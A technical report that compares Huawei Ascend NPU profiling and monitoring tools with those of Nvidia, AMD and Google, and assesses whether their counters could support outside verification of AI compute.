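Huawei's two English references for npu-smi, one for versions 1.0.7 to 1.0.10 and one for version 23.0.3 and later, cover only servers with first-generation chips. Huawei's A2 manual, which lists the 58 query types, seems to exist only in Chinese. An English-speaking administrator with a 910B or 910C may have to rely on third-party guides such as skills.sh, or on the tool's built-in help, which is in English even in the Chinese manual's example.

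Huawei's English manual for DCMI, the library underneath npu-smi, is the *Ascend 950 DCMI API*, last updated around July 2026. It lists 84 functions but applies only to the newest hardware, the Atlas 350. Older chips such as the 910B need a different manual because they use an earlier set of functions, whose names start with `dcmi_` instead of `dcmiv2_`.

Some of the more technical material is in Chinese. Huawei's *Compute部分设计文档*, a design document for the viewer that displays profiling results, explains how the viewer recognizes and reads its data files. This could help anyone writing their own analysis program, but there seems to be no English version.

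Records of code changes can contain information that affects measurements. In a Chinese description of a 2026 change to msPTI, the library for building profilers, Huawei explains that the driver for the "A5" generation now delivers profiling data differently. msPTI therefore has to flush the data channel when it stops collecting, to receive all the data. Profiles collected on this hardware with an earlier version of msPTI might be missing the last records of a run.

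Machine translation can handle the Chinese texts, but finding them is harder because an engineer has to know that a page exists before translating it.

### Misleading names

msprof and msprof op use different names for the same quantity. The share of cycles in which the Cube unit ran is `mac_ratio` in msprof but `aic_cube_ratio` in the msprof op manual from Huawei. A reader who sees both could take the MAC and the Cube for two separate units.

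The DCMI function `dcmiv2_get_device_mac_cnt` almost certainly returns the number of MAC addresses, which identify network ports, because *Interface List* includes it among the network functions. The name could be misread as a count of multiply-accumulate operations, which is what a compute meter needs.

The English title of the page on sampled utilization is "AI Core Instruction Proportion", but Huawei defines the ratios on it as shares of cycles, not of instructions. If a program runs 90 one-cycle Scalar instructions and 10 Cube instructions of 64 cycles each, the Cube instructions are 10% of the instructions but take 88% of the cycles.

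Huawei's *aclrtGetDeviceUtilizationRate* describes a function that returns Cube, Vector and AI CPU usage. It contains the sentence "There is no vector on the Ascend 910 AI Processor", although the first 910 has a Vector unit in every AI Core and msprof reports its cycles. Huawei probably means that the chip has no separate Vector cores. The function returns -1 for Vector usage on this chip, so a script that treats the value as a percentage would calculate wrong averages without raising an error. All of the function's values are meaningless while a profiler is running.

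One metric group in Huawei's *aclprofAicoreMetrics* is named `ACL_AICORE_L0B_AND_WIDTH`, which looks like "L0 bandwidth" with a misplaced underscore. L0B is also the buffer for the right-hand matrix, so a reader could easily assume that the group covers only that buffer.

Ambiguous product names could cause the largest errors. In slides for a compiler tutorial, Huawei (2026) lists an "Atlas 910" from 2022 with 320 TFLOPS and another "Atlas 910" from 2024 with 800 TFLOPS. These are probably the 910B and the 910C without their final letters. Anyone who used the wrong TFLOPS figure to convert utilization into operations would be off by a factor of 2.5.

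The chips have different names in the software. According to Huawei, a programmer builds the driver for Atlas A3 by selecting the target `ascend910_93`, and the resulting package has "A3" in its name. The newest generation is called "A5" in the driver's release notes and in Huawei's *PTO Runtime*, a program for running tasks on Ascend chips, but the generation's build target seems to be `ascend950`.

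A table in Huawei's *runtime* (2025) matches the package names to products, with "910b" for Atlas A2, "A3" for Atlas A3 and "950" for the 950PR and 950DT. Because it comes from Huawei, the table is also better evidence than the university study by You and colleagues that Atlas A2 products use the 910B.

### What Huawei has made public

In December 2025, Huawei published the source code of msprof, msprof op, the CANN runtime and much of the driver. By July 2026, CANN had 67 open-source projects, over 12.44 million lines of code and more than 3,500 monthly active developers, according to TMTPost's *昇腾950超节点真机首展，专为万亿级大模型训练与高并发推理设计* (2026). 中国青年网's *CANN开源开放打造AI人才培养和创新黑土地* (2026) reports that the CANN community has a technical steering committee, project committees and special interest groups, and that companies, universities and individual developers can contribute through these.

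**msprof and msprof op.** msprof's data collection and parsing code is public. Huawei's *MindStudio Ops Profiler* (2025) describes msprof op as "fully open-source" since 31 December 2025. According to Huawei's design document for msprof op, a class called PmuCalculator contains the formulas that turn counter readings into metrics. The manuals don't explain how the two tools calculate `cube_fops`, and the quickest way to find out is probably to read this class and its counterpart in msprof.

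The source code has to match the installed version, and Huawei warns that the latest development code may not. Huawei's instructions for working with released versions of the runtime apply only to CANN 8.5.0 and later, so the public code may be a poor guide to measurements taken with an older version.

The CANN project has published three layers of the driver that run on the host, including DCMI and a directory for collecting profiling data. But the build also downloads compiled files that can't be read as source code, though Huawei calls them "Driver open-source binary libraries". The build targets are the 910B, the 910C and the 950, but not the first 910.

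The driver's directory list includes no source code for npu-smi. A programmer could use DCMI to write a replacement, but couldn't check how npu-smi calculates NPU Util(%) unless Huawei has published the code elsewhere.

Huawei distributes the Ascend firmware as a finished package, and its source code doesn't seem to be public. *快速安装/升级/卸载CANN/Ascend配套软件包*, a blog post on installing the Ascend software, describes the firmware as the chip's operating system plus the software that controls its power supply. npu-smi's readings start in the firmware, so outsiders can't check how the chip produces them.

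The msprof op design document requires hardware counter collection to "strictly follow the chip manual". Huawei doesn't seem to have published this manual in any language.

### Is there a list of counter codes?

No complete list of the counter codes seems to be public. The Chinese manual for CANN 7.0.0 and the English ones for 8.0.0 and 9.0.0 all give the same six example codes for the Custom option (0x49, 0x8, 0x15, 0x1b, 0x64 and 0x10), without explaining what they count. Huawei also doesn't specify which permitted values have a counter. The programming interface identifies the metric groups by name and doesn't give the codes behind them.

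msprof can also count events on the TS CPU, the processor that schedules tasks on the chip, but neither the English nor the Chinese page about these events lists them. Huawei's *ts_cpu_pmu_events (TS CPU PMU Events)* and the Chinese version, *ts_cpu_pmu_events(TS CPU PMU事件数据)*, both describe a results table with one column for the event's code and another for its name. A user can learn the names by running msprof and looking at the results.

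Other chips, including some of Huawei's own, have better documentation in this respect. The Linux kernel documentation's *HiSilicon SoC uncore Performance Monitoring Unit (PMU)* covers processors from Huawei's chip design subsidiary, and users can list the available events with the standard command `perf list`. Qualcomm's *PMU events* defines the Hexagon processor's events and gives their numeric codes.

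An outsider could reconstruct part of the Ascend list from the profiler's source code. The profiler requests events from the driver by number, so the source should include the codes for the predefined metric groups, but it may not include codes for events that no group uses.

A researcher could test the rest by running three programs, one that only multiplies matrices, one that uses only the Vector units and one that only copies data, to see which codes respond to each. The old range of 110 codes would take 42 runs in total. The new range of about two billion would take 268 million runs per program, or 85 years at 10 seconds per run, so the researcher would have to guess where the real codes are.

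Even a successful search would only show what makes a counter go up. A code that responds to matrix multiplication could count instructions, busy cycles or completed tiles, and it would take further tests to tell which. The manuals also don't explain what happens when a counter reaches its maximum or how long it keeps its value after the software switches it off.

### Who can work with this documentation?

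The English documentation is enough for a programmer who tunes operators. The predefined metric groups cover the usual questions, such as whether the Cube unit is waiting for data, so the programmer rarely needs raw counter codes. Confusing field names waste time, but anyone with a chip can run a small test to find out what a field means.

An independent researcher can now do much more than before December 2025. They could learn how msprof calculates its metrics by reading the code, and fill in part of the missing event list through experiments. Access to hardware may be the bigger obstacle. The CANN community offers CANNLab, a free cloud environment for writing operators and tuning their performance, but it is unclear whether people outside China can use it or whether it exposes the hardware counters.

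Better translations would not help an inspector much. The inspector would need an exact definition of every counter in the meter, and could probably get these only from Huawei's chip manual. Huawei might share the manual confidentially, but other governments would then have to accept definitions that outside experts can't examine. The inspector would also need a fixed list of output fields for each product and software version, which Huawei's manuals don't provide.

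## How do Ascend's figures compare with those of Nvidia, AMD and Google?

Most of Ascend's figures have close counterparts on Nvidia and AMD chips, although the names often differ and a few figures with similar names measure different things. The biggest difference is in how operations are counted. Nvidia and AMD document separate counts for each number format, while msprof prints a single total, `cube_fops`, without a published formula.

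An Ascend AI Core is roughly comparable to an Nvidia streaming multiprocessor (SM) or an AMD compute unit (CU). The Cube unit's counterparts are Nvidia's Tensor Cores and the AMD units that run matrix fused multiply-add (MFMA) instructions.

The tools are similar too. Like npu-smi, nvidia-smi and amd-smi show the state of each device. Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) reads hardware counters across a cluster while jobs run. Nvidia's Nsight Compute and AMD's ROCm Compute Profiler examine single kernels in detail, as msprof op does.

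| Quantity | Ascend | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device busy time | `NPU Util(%)` or `AICore(%)` in npu-smi, without an exact published definition | GPU utilization in nvidia-smi: share of the sample period in which at least one kernel ran | `GFX-Uti` in amd-smi: usage of the graphics engine |
| Share of cores with work | `cube_utilization` for one operator; AI Core utilization when sampling | SM Activity (`PROF_SM_ACTIVE`): share of time with at least one warp on an SM, averaged over all SMs | CU Utilization: share of cycles in a kernel in which any vector unit of a CU was working |
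| Matrix-unit activity | `mac_ratio`: Cube cycles / cycles in which the cores had the task | Tensor Activity (`PROF_PIPE_TENSOR_ACTIVE`): share of cycles in which the tensor pipe was active | MFMA Utilization: busy MFMA cycles / total CU cycles |
| Operations by number format | `cube_fops`: one total, with separate cycle ratios for FP16 and INT8 | `sm__ops_path_tensor_...`: operations by input format, most also by sparsity | MFMA FLOPs (F8, F16, BF16, F32, F64) and MFMA IOPs (Int8), per second |
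| Memory traffic | Read and write speeds of main memory | `PROF_DRAM_ACTIVE`: share of cycles in which data moved to or from device memory | L2-Fabric Read BW and Write BW: bytes per second between the L2 cache and the chip's internal network |
| Power | `Power(W)` | `nvmlDeviceGetPowerUsage`, in milliwatts | `Power-Usage` |
| Running totals | None apparent | Energy in millijoules since the driver last reloaded | Energy consumed; accumulated activity (`gfx_activity_acc`) |

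### Which figures match?

The utilization that nvidia-smi prints is the crudest measure in the table. According to Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025), it is the percentage of a sample period, which lasts between 1/6 of a second and 1 second, during which one or more kernels were running. According to a reply in the forum thread *GPU utilization*, a single thread on one SM is enough to reach 100%, and an A100 has 108 SMs. Huawei doesn't specify whether npu-smi averages over the AI Cores. If it does, one busy core on a 910B2 would read as about 4%, and comparing the two percentages would be meaningless.

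The closest counterpart to `cube_utilization` is Nvidia's SM Activity, although the name suggests a measure of the matrix units. Nvidia's *Profiling*, the manual page for DCGM's hardware counters, explains that a kernel scores 0.2 whether it occupies a fifth of the SMs for the whole interval or all of them for a fifth of the interval. Within a single operator, `cube_utilization` behaves the same way. Both figures count cores that are only waiting for data, which is why Nvidia considers an SM Activity of at least 0.8 necessary but not sufficient for effective use of the chip.

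AMD's version is CU Utilization. According to AMD's *System Speed-of-Light*, a low value can mean that a kernel is too small for the chip or divides its work unevenly. Nvidia's SM Occupancy has no equivalent among the Ascend figures. It is the number of warps (groups of 32 threads) on an SM as a share of the maximum that fits, so an SM can be active all the time and still have low occupancy.

`mac_ratio` and Tensor Activity both measure the share of time the matrix units ran, but `mac_ratio` counts only the time in which a core has a task, while Tensor Activity counts all cycles in the interval. The Ascend figure closest to Tensor Activity is therefore `cube_utilization` multiplied by `mac_ratio`.

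Nsight Compute can express a counter as a percentage of its peak rate over either active cycles or all elapsed cycles, according to Nvidia's *Profiling Guide*. The active-cycle percentage closely matches `mac_ratio`. AMD's MFMA Utilization covers the kernel's whole duration, so it is closer to Tensor Activity.

Even a good activity figure doesn't measure speed. In a load test from Nvidia, an A100 multiplied FP16 matrices at about 253 TFLOPS, or 81% of its 312 TFLOPS peak, with a Tensor Activity of 0.93. A clock running at 87% of its maximum would explain the difference, because Tensor Activity counts cycles regardless of how long they take.

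Nvidia also has two matrix pipelines with similar names, "tensor" and "tc", which are different according to the tool's description. The tc pipeline runs matrix instructions whose names start with UTC. The Nvidia developer forum thread *Why my kernel only show in some Roofline graph* gives an example in which Nvidia's Thor chip uses one of these, UTCHMMA, and the matching operation counter has "utchmma" in its name. A monitoring script written for older chips could read the wrong counter and miss this work.

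DCGM is better suited to continuous monitoring than the tools Huawei documents. It reports Tensor Activity once per second by default and up to ten times per second, with low overhead. msprof's sampled mode is faster, but its 30-day limit and unknown overhead make it harder to leave on. However, DCGM conflicts with Nsight Compute over the counters, so an engineer has to pause DCGM before profiling a job with Nsight Compute, and DCGM returns blank values until someone resumes it. Some chips also can't collect every metric at once, so DCGM switches between groups of metrics, and sampling too fast then produces zeros.

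### Counting operations

Nsight Compute has the most detailed operation counts. The forum thread *Tensor Core Flops* lists counters for seven input formats: BF16, FP16, TF32, FP64 and integers of 8, 4 and 1 bits. Most formats have separate counters for operations with and without sparsity, in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a matrix. The counters appear in version 2025.3.0, but the user who started the thread couldn't find them in version 2025.2.1.0.

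AMD sorts matrix operations by input format, regardless of the format of the result. ROCm Compute Profiler reports these operations as a rate, which you multiply by the kernel's duration to get a total. Counts for 8-bit floating-point operations are available only from the MI300 series onwards. The MI350 series has a single instruction count for 4-bit and 6-bit numbers combined.

AMD's *Pipeline metrics* also publishes the counting rules for the vector units, and they show how much such rules can matter:

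- A floating-point multiply-add is two operations, but an integer instruction is always one.
- A packed instruction that adds two pairs of numbers counts as a single addition.
- An instruction for 64 work items counts in full even if the program has switched all 64 off. A multiply-add is then 128 FLOP, although the chip produces no result.

AMD doesn't make clear whether the integer rule applies to 8-bit matrix operations. If it does, AMD's count for an 8-bit matrix multiplication would be half the usual one. Users can at least read these rules and correct for them, which isn't yet possible for `cube_fops`.

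Instruction counts are hard to convert into operation counts on Nvidia chips, as Cube instruction counts are on Ascend. A reply in *Number of floating point operations in one HMMA instruction* explains that the number of operations per matrix instruction depends on the chip's architecture and on which of the instruction's many variants is used. The reply recommends using the operation counters instead.

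### Memory, power and running totals

"Memory utilization" is another name with several meanings. In nvidia-smi, it is the share of time the chip spent reading or writing its memory, while `HBM-Usage` in npu-smi is the amount of memory in use. An idle chip holding a large model would show low memory utilization in nvidia-smi but high `HBM-Usage` in npu-smi. npu-smi's separate percentage for memory bandwidth is a better match for the nvidia-smi figure.

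Actual memory traffic is easiest to compare in bytes. msprof and ROCm Compute Profiler report bytes per second, although AMD's tool measures traffic at the edge of the L2 cache. DCGM reports a share of cycles, which reaches only about 0.8 in practice when the memory is fully busy.

Nvidia and AMD both provide running totals that npu-smi seems to lack, but these totals measure energy or activity rather than operations. Nvidia's *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_total_energy_consumption* returns a chip's total energy use, which resets when the driver reloads. The total may be inaccurate at low load. In the forum thread *Value from nvmlDeviceGetTotalEnergyConsumption seems to be off by a factor*, a user measured an idle chip drawing about 32 watts, which should have added 160 joules every five seconds, but the counter rose by only 70 to 100.

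AMD's amd-smi prints energy consumed and, on the MI300 and newer chips, running totals for throttling, which can help explain a slow clock. AMD's *Data Fields* also lists `gfx_activity_acc` and `gfx_busy_acc`, whose names suggest accumulated engine activity. Such a total would help check that a monitor hadn't missed any busy periods, but it couldn't show whether the chip spent them multiplying matrices.

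### The same multiplication on three chips

The example multiplication from the first section (4,096 × 4,096 times 4,096 × 5,120, in FP16) needs 172 billion FLOP on any chip. Suppose the software divides the answer into 640 tiles of 128 × 256 numbers and gives each core one tile at a time:

- A 910B2 has 24 Cube cores and needs 27 rounds. In the last round, 8 cores have nothing to do.
- An A100 has 108 SMs and needs 6 rounds, also with 8 idle SMs in the last one.
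- AMD's MI300X has 304 CUs and needs 3 rounds. Only 32 tiles remain for the last, so 272 CUs are idle.

Assume also that the matrix units run for 90% of the time in which a core has a tile, that the A100's clock is at 87% of its maximum as in Nvidia's load test, and that the other two chips run at full clock. Ignoring scheduling time, the tools should show roughly this:

| Reading | 910B2 | A100 | MI300X |
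|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cores with work | 99% (`cube_utilization`) | 99% (SM Activity) | 70% (CU Utilization) |
| Matrix units, while cores had work | 90% (`mac_ratio`) | 90% (Nsight Compute, active cycles) | Not among the figures above |
| Matrix units, all cycles | 89% (by multiplying) | 89% (Tensor Activity) | 63% (MFMA Utilization) |
| Operations | 172 billion, if `cube_fops` counts FP16 as expected | 172 billion | 172 billion (rate × duration) |
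| Duration | 0.55 ms | 0.71 ms | 0.21 ms |
| Share of peak speed | 89% | 77% | 63% |

The MI300X finishes first but has the lowest percentages because the tiles don't divide evenly among its many cores. A programmer would probably choose smaller tiles for it. The A100 loses another 12 percentage points because of its slower clock, which none of the activity figures reflect.

The readings for SM Activity and Tensor Activity are for a program that repeats the multiplication without pausing, because DCGM averages over at least a tenth of a second. The nvidia-smi reading is also for continuous repetition, which would show as 100%. A single run on the A100 fills only 0.4% of even nvidia-smi's shortest sample period.

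Google's TPU records how long each operation took. The number of floating-point operations normally comes from Google's XLA compiler, which estimates it from the matrix shapes, much as Huawei's `operator_mfu` does. XLA's estimate for this multiplication should also be 172 billion. A TPUv5e peaks at 197 TFLOPS, so the multiplication would take at least 0.87 milliseconds.

### What happened when researchers compared eight platforms

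The broadest recent comparison of profiling data doesn't include Ascend. Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The xPU-athalon*, ran language models on Nvidia's A100 and H100, AMD's MI300X, Google's TPUv5e, and accelerators from Cerebras, SambaNova, Groq and Intel (Gaudi). The only measurement they could get on every platform was the total time a job took.

One study found a compute utilization figure on every platform it covered except Groq, but the definitions differ. Nvidia's figure refers to its streaming multiprocessors (SMs), for example, while Cerebras's refers to floating-point operations. For Google's TPUs, the study used tpu-info, which provided compute and memory utilization but not power or temperature. Some of the gaps come from the choice of tools. The study lists no memory-bandwidth utilization for Nvidia because it used nvidia-smi and the PyTorch profiler, whereas DCGM has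 that metric.

Power was also hard to compare. Depending on the platform, a reading was available every millisecond or only every ten minutes. On the Cerebras and SambaNova machines, the researchers needed administrators' help to get readings from the rack's power supply. Idle power was about 20% of the rated maximum for the Nvidia and AMD chips, 40% for SambaNova and 80% for Cerebras. Generating text, which depends mostly on memory speed, used 50 to 60% of the rated maximum power on Nvidia chips and 80% on AMD's. A rule for estimating computation from electricity use would therefore need separate calibration for each type of chip, including Ascend.

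Ascend would do well by the study's criteria. Its tools report times for individual operators, power, temperature, compute utilization, memory use and memory bandwidth, which is more than Golden and colleagues could obtain from several of the newer accelerators. Ascend's main problem is unclear definitions, which the study also found elsewhere.

### Converting to a common unit

Adding up operation counts is the simplest way to compare chips because it requires neither a clock frequency nor a peak speed. When only a percentage is available, the comparison requires both. With either method, the parties to a common standard would have to agree on how to treat number formats, padding and sparsity.

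In one hour at its Cube peak, a 910B2 performs 1.3 × 10^18 operations in FP16 or 2.5 × 10^18 with 8-bit integers, so a plain count would double when a developer switched to 8-bit numbers. Counting each 8-bit operation as half would keep the total the same, which makes sense for measuring how much of the hardware someone used. A plain count is better for measuring how many calculations went into a model. The meter has to record the format in both cases.

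Peak speeds are easy to mix up. Golden and colleagues, for example, list 624 TFLOPS for the A100, which assumes sparsity, and 197 for the TPUv5e, which doesn't. These figures make the A100 look 3.2 times as fast, but without sparsity it is 1.6 times as fast. A similar mistake is possible with Ascend chips if it isn't clear whether the peak includes the Vector units.

AMD calculates percentages of peak from the highest possible clock frequency and warns that this may be unrealistic. Nvidia's Nsight Compute and Huawei's msprof op also affect the clock during profiling. By default, Nsight Compute tries to hold the chip at its base frequency, while msprof op first runs the operator several times so that the clock can rise. Speeds from these two tools are therefore not directly comparable, even if both are accurate.

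In *How Much Parallelism Is "Free"?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the operations a model theoretically needs with those an Nvidia H20 actually ran. In mixture-of-experts layers, the chip often ran more, and the number rose in steps because the software pads each expert's last tile. If an expert receives 70 tokens, software with 64-row tiles processes 128 rows, 60% more than the 80 rows processed with 16-row tiles. A standard based on executed operations would therefore give different totals for the same model and text, depending on the software.

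**Sparsity.** Nvidia's Tensor Cores can skip half of the multiplications if two of every four neighbouring values are zero. The example multiplication would then take 86 billion performed operations, but Nvidia's advertised peak with sparsity also includes the skipped ones. Nvidia has separate counters that show when a program uses this feature, but anyone converting their values would still have to check whether they include the skipped operations.

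Ascend's tools supply part of this information:

| Needed for conversion | What Ascend's tools supply |
|---|---|
| Number format | msprof gives the input formats of each operator and Cube ratios for FP16 and INT8; npu-smi gives nothing |
| Peak rate | msprof-analyze selects one by chip and format, but Huawei doesn't specify whether it includes the Vector units |
| Clock | NPU Exporter and Huawei Cloud record it; so does the msprof timeline on the 910B and 910C |
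| Padding | msprof gives the true input shapes, but it is unclear whether `cube_fops` includes padding |
| Sparsity | No separate figure in msprof's metric groups |

For now, the best common unit is probably the number of operations calculated from matrix shapes, recorded with the number format. Software for Ascend, Nvidia and Google chips can already produce this number, and it doesn't change with the clock, the tile size or the advertised peak. The total omits custom operators that have no formula. An engineer can look for this missing work on an Nvidia chip by comparing the total with the hardware's operation counts, but the same check won't be possible on an Ascend chip until someone establishes what `cube_fops` counts.

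## Could an outside inspector rely on a count from an Ascend chip?

An outside inspector cannot at present rely on a count from an Ascend chip unless they already trust its owner. Every msprof and npu-smi reading passes through software on the owner's server, which the owner can change, so the inspector depends on the owner's honesty however exact the counters are. The same is true of Nvidia's readings. Ascend chips have some of the security features that a trustworthy meter would need, but there is no public sign that Huawei uses them to protect performance readings.

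### What a trustworthy meter needs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early proposal for monitoring AI chips, suggested checking model weights instead of counting operations. Each chip's firmware would pause the chip's work at random moments and record a hash (a short cryptographic fingerprint) of the weights in memory. The owner would keep the weights and a full record of every training run. An inspector would later pick some chips at random, read their hashes and ask for the records that explain them. A hash without a matching record would point to an undeclared run.

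The inspector only has to find one chip that took part in the run:

**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of chips in the run × chance that a chip has a hash)^(chips inspected)**

Suppose an owner has 100,000 910B3 chips and, within 30 days, exceeds the limit for a training run by 10^25 FLOP. Even at peak speed, this takes about 13,100 chips, or 13% of them. If each chip records a hash every ten days on average, as in Shavit's example, 95% of the chips used will have at least one. Inspecting 18 of the owner's chips would give a just over 90% chance of revealing the run. With 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the inspector would have to check 62 for the same chance, because the run needs fewer of the faster chips.

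This shortcut doesn't work when the meters are used to produce a total, because the total must include a number from every chip. Random inspections could still show whether someone has tampered with the meters.

The first problem is coverage, because a meter can help only with known data centres. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an agreement has to specify which types of chip it tracks, and inspectors have to verify all the compute above its threshold. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish between accounting for the use of known data centres and making sure there are no hidden ones.

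The record also has to be cumulative. For cloud providers, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests calculating each customer's total from existing logs:

**compute = peak FLOP/s × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators**

The count would be easy to calculate from Ascend's monitoring data, but it could be far too high if it relied on a utilization figure based on busy time.

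An inspector must be able to tell which chip produced each reading, so the chip normally signs it with a private key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes protecting this key as the main security issue when chips report their own location, because anyone who extracted it could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. If the key were used to sign meter readings, the same person could sign invented ones.

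Shavit expects that an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat a chip's security features, and relies on inspectors to find the resulting damage. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also argues for hardware that reveals tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than tamper-proof hardware.

Owners will want to keep their models, data and code confidential. A total count reveals little about them, but msprof's table of operators lists the shape of every input, from which an expert could work out much of a model's design.

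No AI chip seems to have a meter that meets all these requirements. Ansari classifies on-chip metering as technically plausible but without a working prototype, and cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, plus another 4 years before enough chips have it. Engineers have proposed three designs:

- Thousands of small security blocks across the chip each keep a usage allowance that falls with every authorized computation. On an H100, 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of the chip's area.
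- A separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure monitors everything that goes into and out of the AI chip.
- The chipmaker adapts the performance counters that the chip already has. This is the cheapest design, but Ansari considers it the weakest against an adversary.

Using Ascend's existing counters would be an example of the third design.

Even a perfect total would be enough to check compliance only with rules about the amount of computing. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that a model's total training FLOP is little help in determining whether a company deploys only approved models or uses them for forbidden purposes.

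### How Ascend compares with these requirements

In the table, "not offered" means that Huawei's manuals describe a tool that works differently. "No public evidence" means that the feature may exist in the firmware or in unpublished documents.

| Requirement | What Ascend has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complete coverage | msprof can sample a whole device for up to 30 days, but an administrator has to start it | Compulsory, permanent counting is not offered |
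| Cumulative record | npu-smi shows current values | No public evidence of a lifetime total of operations |
| Device identity | A hardware root of trust and signed identity reports | Offered, but Huawei doesn't specify for which chips |
| Signed readings | Signatures for firmware, installation packages and security reports | No public evidence for performance readings |
| Protection against tampering | Secure boot blocks unauthorized firmware | Offered for firmware; no public evidence for counters |
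| Confidentiality | A protected mode hides models and data from the server's administrator | Offered for the workload, but not for msprof's output |

An inspector could ask Huawei about the features without public evidence. Permanent counting would require Huawei to change its tools.

### Who controls the reading?

| Step | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Counter in the chip | Huawei as designer, with TSMC or SMIC as manufacturer |
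| Firmware | Huawei, which supplies a finished package |
| Driver on the host | Huawei writes it, and the host's administrator chooses which version to install |
| msprof, npu-smi or NPU Exporter | The host's administrator |
| Stored files and the final report | The owner |

Huawei lets users build the driver from published source code, which gives the owner control over it. The public code also helps inspectors, because both sides could examine one version and agree to use it. Inspectors would still need proof that the server was running that version when it took the readings.

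On Huawei Cloud, a single company controls every step after manufacturing. Shavit saw a problem in such cases, because a chipmaker and an owner who worked together could put a hidden off switch for the logging in the firmware. A foreign inspector might assume that Huawei would work with any Chinese owner in this way. Cankaya's design assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its domestic companies collude. Neither side then trusts a processor it didn't make itself, even after inspecting it, so the United States would not accept a signature from an Ascend chip, nor would China accept one from an Nvidia chip.

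### What do Huawei's signatures cover?

In a security white paper, Huawei (2025) describes a hardware root of trust in Ascend NPUs. This is a protected part of the chip from which all other security checks start. It supports secure boot, which lets the chip run only firmware that Huawei has authorized. It also supports the Device Identity Composition Engine (DICE), a standard method of deriving a chip's cryptographic identity from a built-in secret and the chip's firmware.

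The chip can prove its identity and security status to a remote user through an attestation report. Huawei also mentions continuous checks of key files, access rules and "NPU running status", but doesn't define this last term. It probably refers to the state of the software rather than how hard the chip is working, because the stated purpose is to prevent unauthorized changes to software, though it could in principle include performance data.

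Huawei reports Common Criteria security certification for the boot firmware, the BIOS, the security module's firmware and the server-management software. This list doesn't include the driver, msprof or npu-smi. The white paper also refers to Ascend NPUs in general, so it is unclear whether a first-generation 910 has the same protection as a 950PR.

Huawei's confidential computing mode for the NPU keeps models and user data in private memory, and Huawei classifies the host's operating system, drivers and AI runtime as untrusted. msprof and npu-smi readings leave the chip through that same driver, so under Huawei's own security design they are outside the trusted area once they reach the host. It is also unclear whether msprof works in this mode at all, since detailed counter readings could reveal information about the protected model.

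Three other Ascend features involve certificates or signatures, but none of them signs a utilization figure or a cycle count. The `ascend-cert` command in Huawei's *Signature Verification* checks that nobody has altered an installation package. The certificates in Huawei's *Configuring Certificates* secure the connection to a key-management service. According to Huawei, an npu-smi command with "cert" in its name only sets how many days' warning the user gets before a certificate expires.

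The host can supply another part of the proof. Many Ascend servers use Huawei's Kunpeng processors, which have their own root of trust. According to Huawei's *Hardware RoT*, the company programs its keys permanently into the hardware. According to Huawei's Kunpeng documentation, attestation on these servers can cover the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the configuration and applications. The person checking the report normally supplies a random number for the server to include in it, so that an old report can't pass for a new one.

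In principle, these features could be combined into a basic meter:

1. The inspector sends a random number.
2. The NPU signs a report showing that it is running approved firmware.
3. The host signs a report showing that it is running an approved kernel, driver and metering program.
4. The metering program reads the counters, adds the random number and the time, and signs the result.

Huawei doesn't describe such a system. It would have to prevent changes to the software after the checks, and the inspector would still have to trust Huawei's keys. In a stronger version, the NPU's firmware would sign the cycle count itself, so the driver couldn't alter it without detection. Shavit's list of necessary features includes most of what this requires, namely verified firmware, protection against returning to an older version, and the ability to sign messages.

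It is unknown whether Huawei could add this to chips already in use. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that current chips lack hardware mechanisms of this kind and that adding them later requires suitable firmware to be there already. Ascend's secure boot would help, but it also means only Huawei could authorize the new firmware.

### Are Nvidia's readings any more trustworthy?

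Nvidia's counters are better documented than Ascend's, but an owner can alter them in the same general way. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) object in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that utilization counters, on-chip clocks and memory-traffic figures all "read silicon the operator controls", and they make no exception for Nvidia. Relying on these measurements would require tamper-resistant ways of reading the data and attested monitoring firmware, neither of which exists yet.

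Ansari reaches a similar conclusion about the H100. Nvidia designed the chip's counters for debugging, and software can access them through firmware interfaces. Nvidia has used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips, so a manufacturer can restrict workloads on chips it has already sold. But limiting mining is much simpler than producing a count that a rival government would accept.

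Nvidia's better documentation therefore helps mainly when the owner is honest. Against a dishonest owner, neither company's counts are enough without an independent check.

### Checking a count without trusting the chip

#### Power

An inspector can attach a sensor to a power cable without using any of the owner's software. Every operation needs energy, so the total energy used sets an upper limit on how much computing took place. The limit is loose because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage.

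Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much undeclared work a power record can't rule out, as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format:

**hidden share = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + ΔE / (r_hidden × capacity)**

Here h is the share of the capacity that the declared work uses. The declared work needs between r_low and r_high joules per operation, and undeclared work needs at least r_hidden. ΔE is the uncertainty about the energy used for everything except computing.

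In an example with invented numbers, the declared work uses half the machine's capacity and needs between 0.8 and 1.2 picojoules per operation. Undeclared work needs at least 0.5 picojoules per operation, and the machine's other energy use is known exactly. The hidden work could then be as much as 0.5 × (1.2 − 0.8) / 0.5, or 40% of the machine's capacity.

The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free, and the smaller of the two limits applies. If half the time is free on an A100, hidden 8-bit operations could equal 100% of the chip's FP16 capacity, because they run twice as fast as FP16 operations. On a 950PR the limit would be 200%, because 4-bit operations run four times as fast as FP16.

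For the A100, the hidden share could be as high as 116% with power measurements alone, and it was at least 41% in one test schedule. The upper limit fell to 5.9% under the strictest conditions, which include letting the inspector rerun the declared work under observed operating conditions.

Nobody seems to have published the corresponding values for Ascend. If the A100's values applied to 10,000 910B3 chips running for 30 days, the results would be:

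| What the inspector has | Hidden operations that remain possible |
|---|---|
| Power record only, worst case | 8.9 × 10^24 |
| Power record only, test schedule | At least 3.1 × 10^24 |
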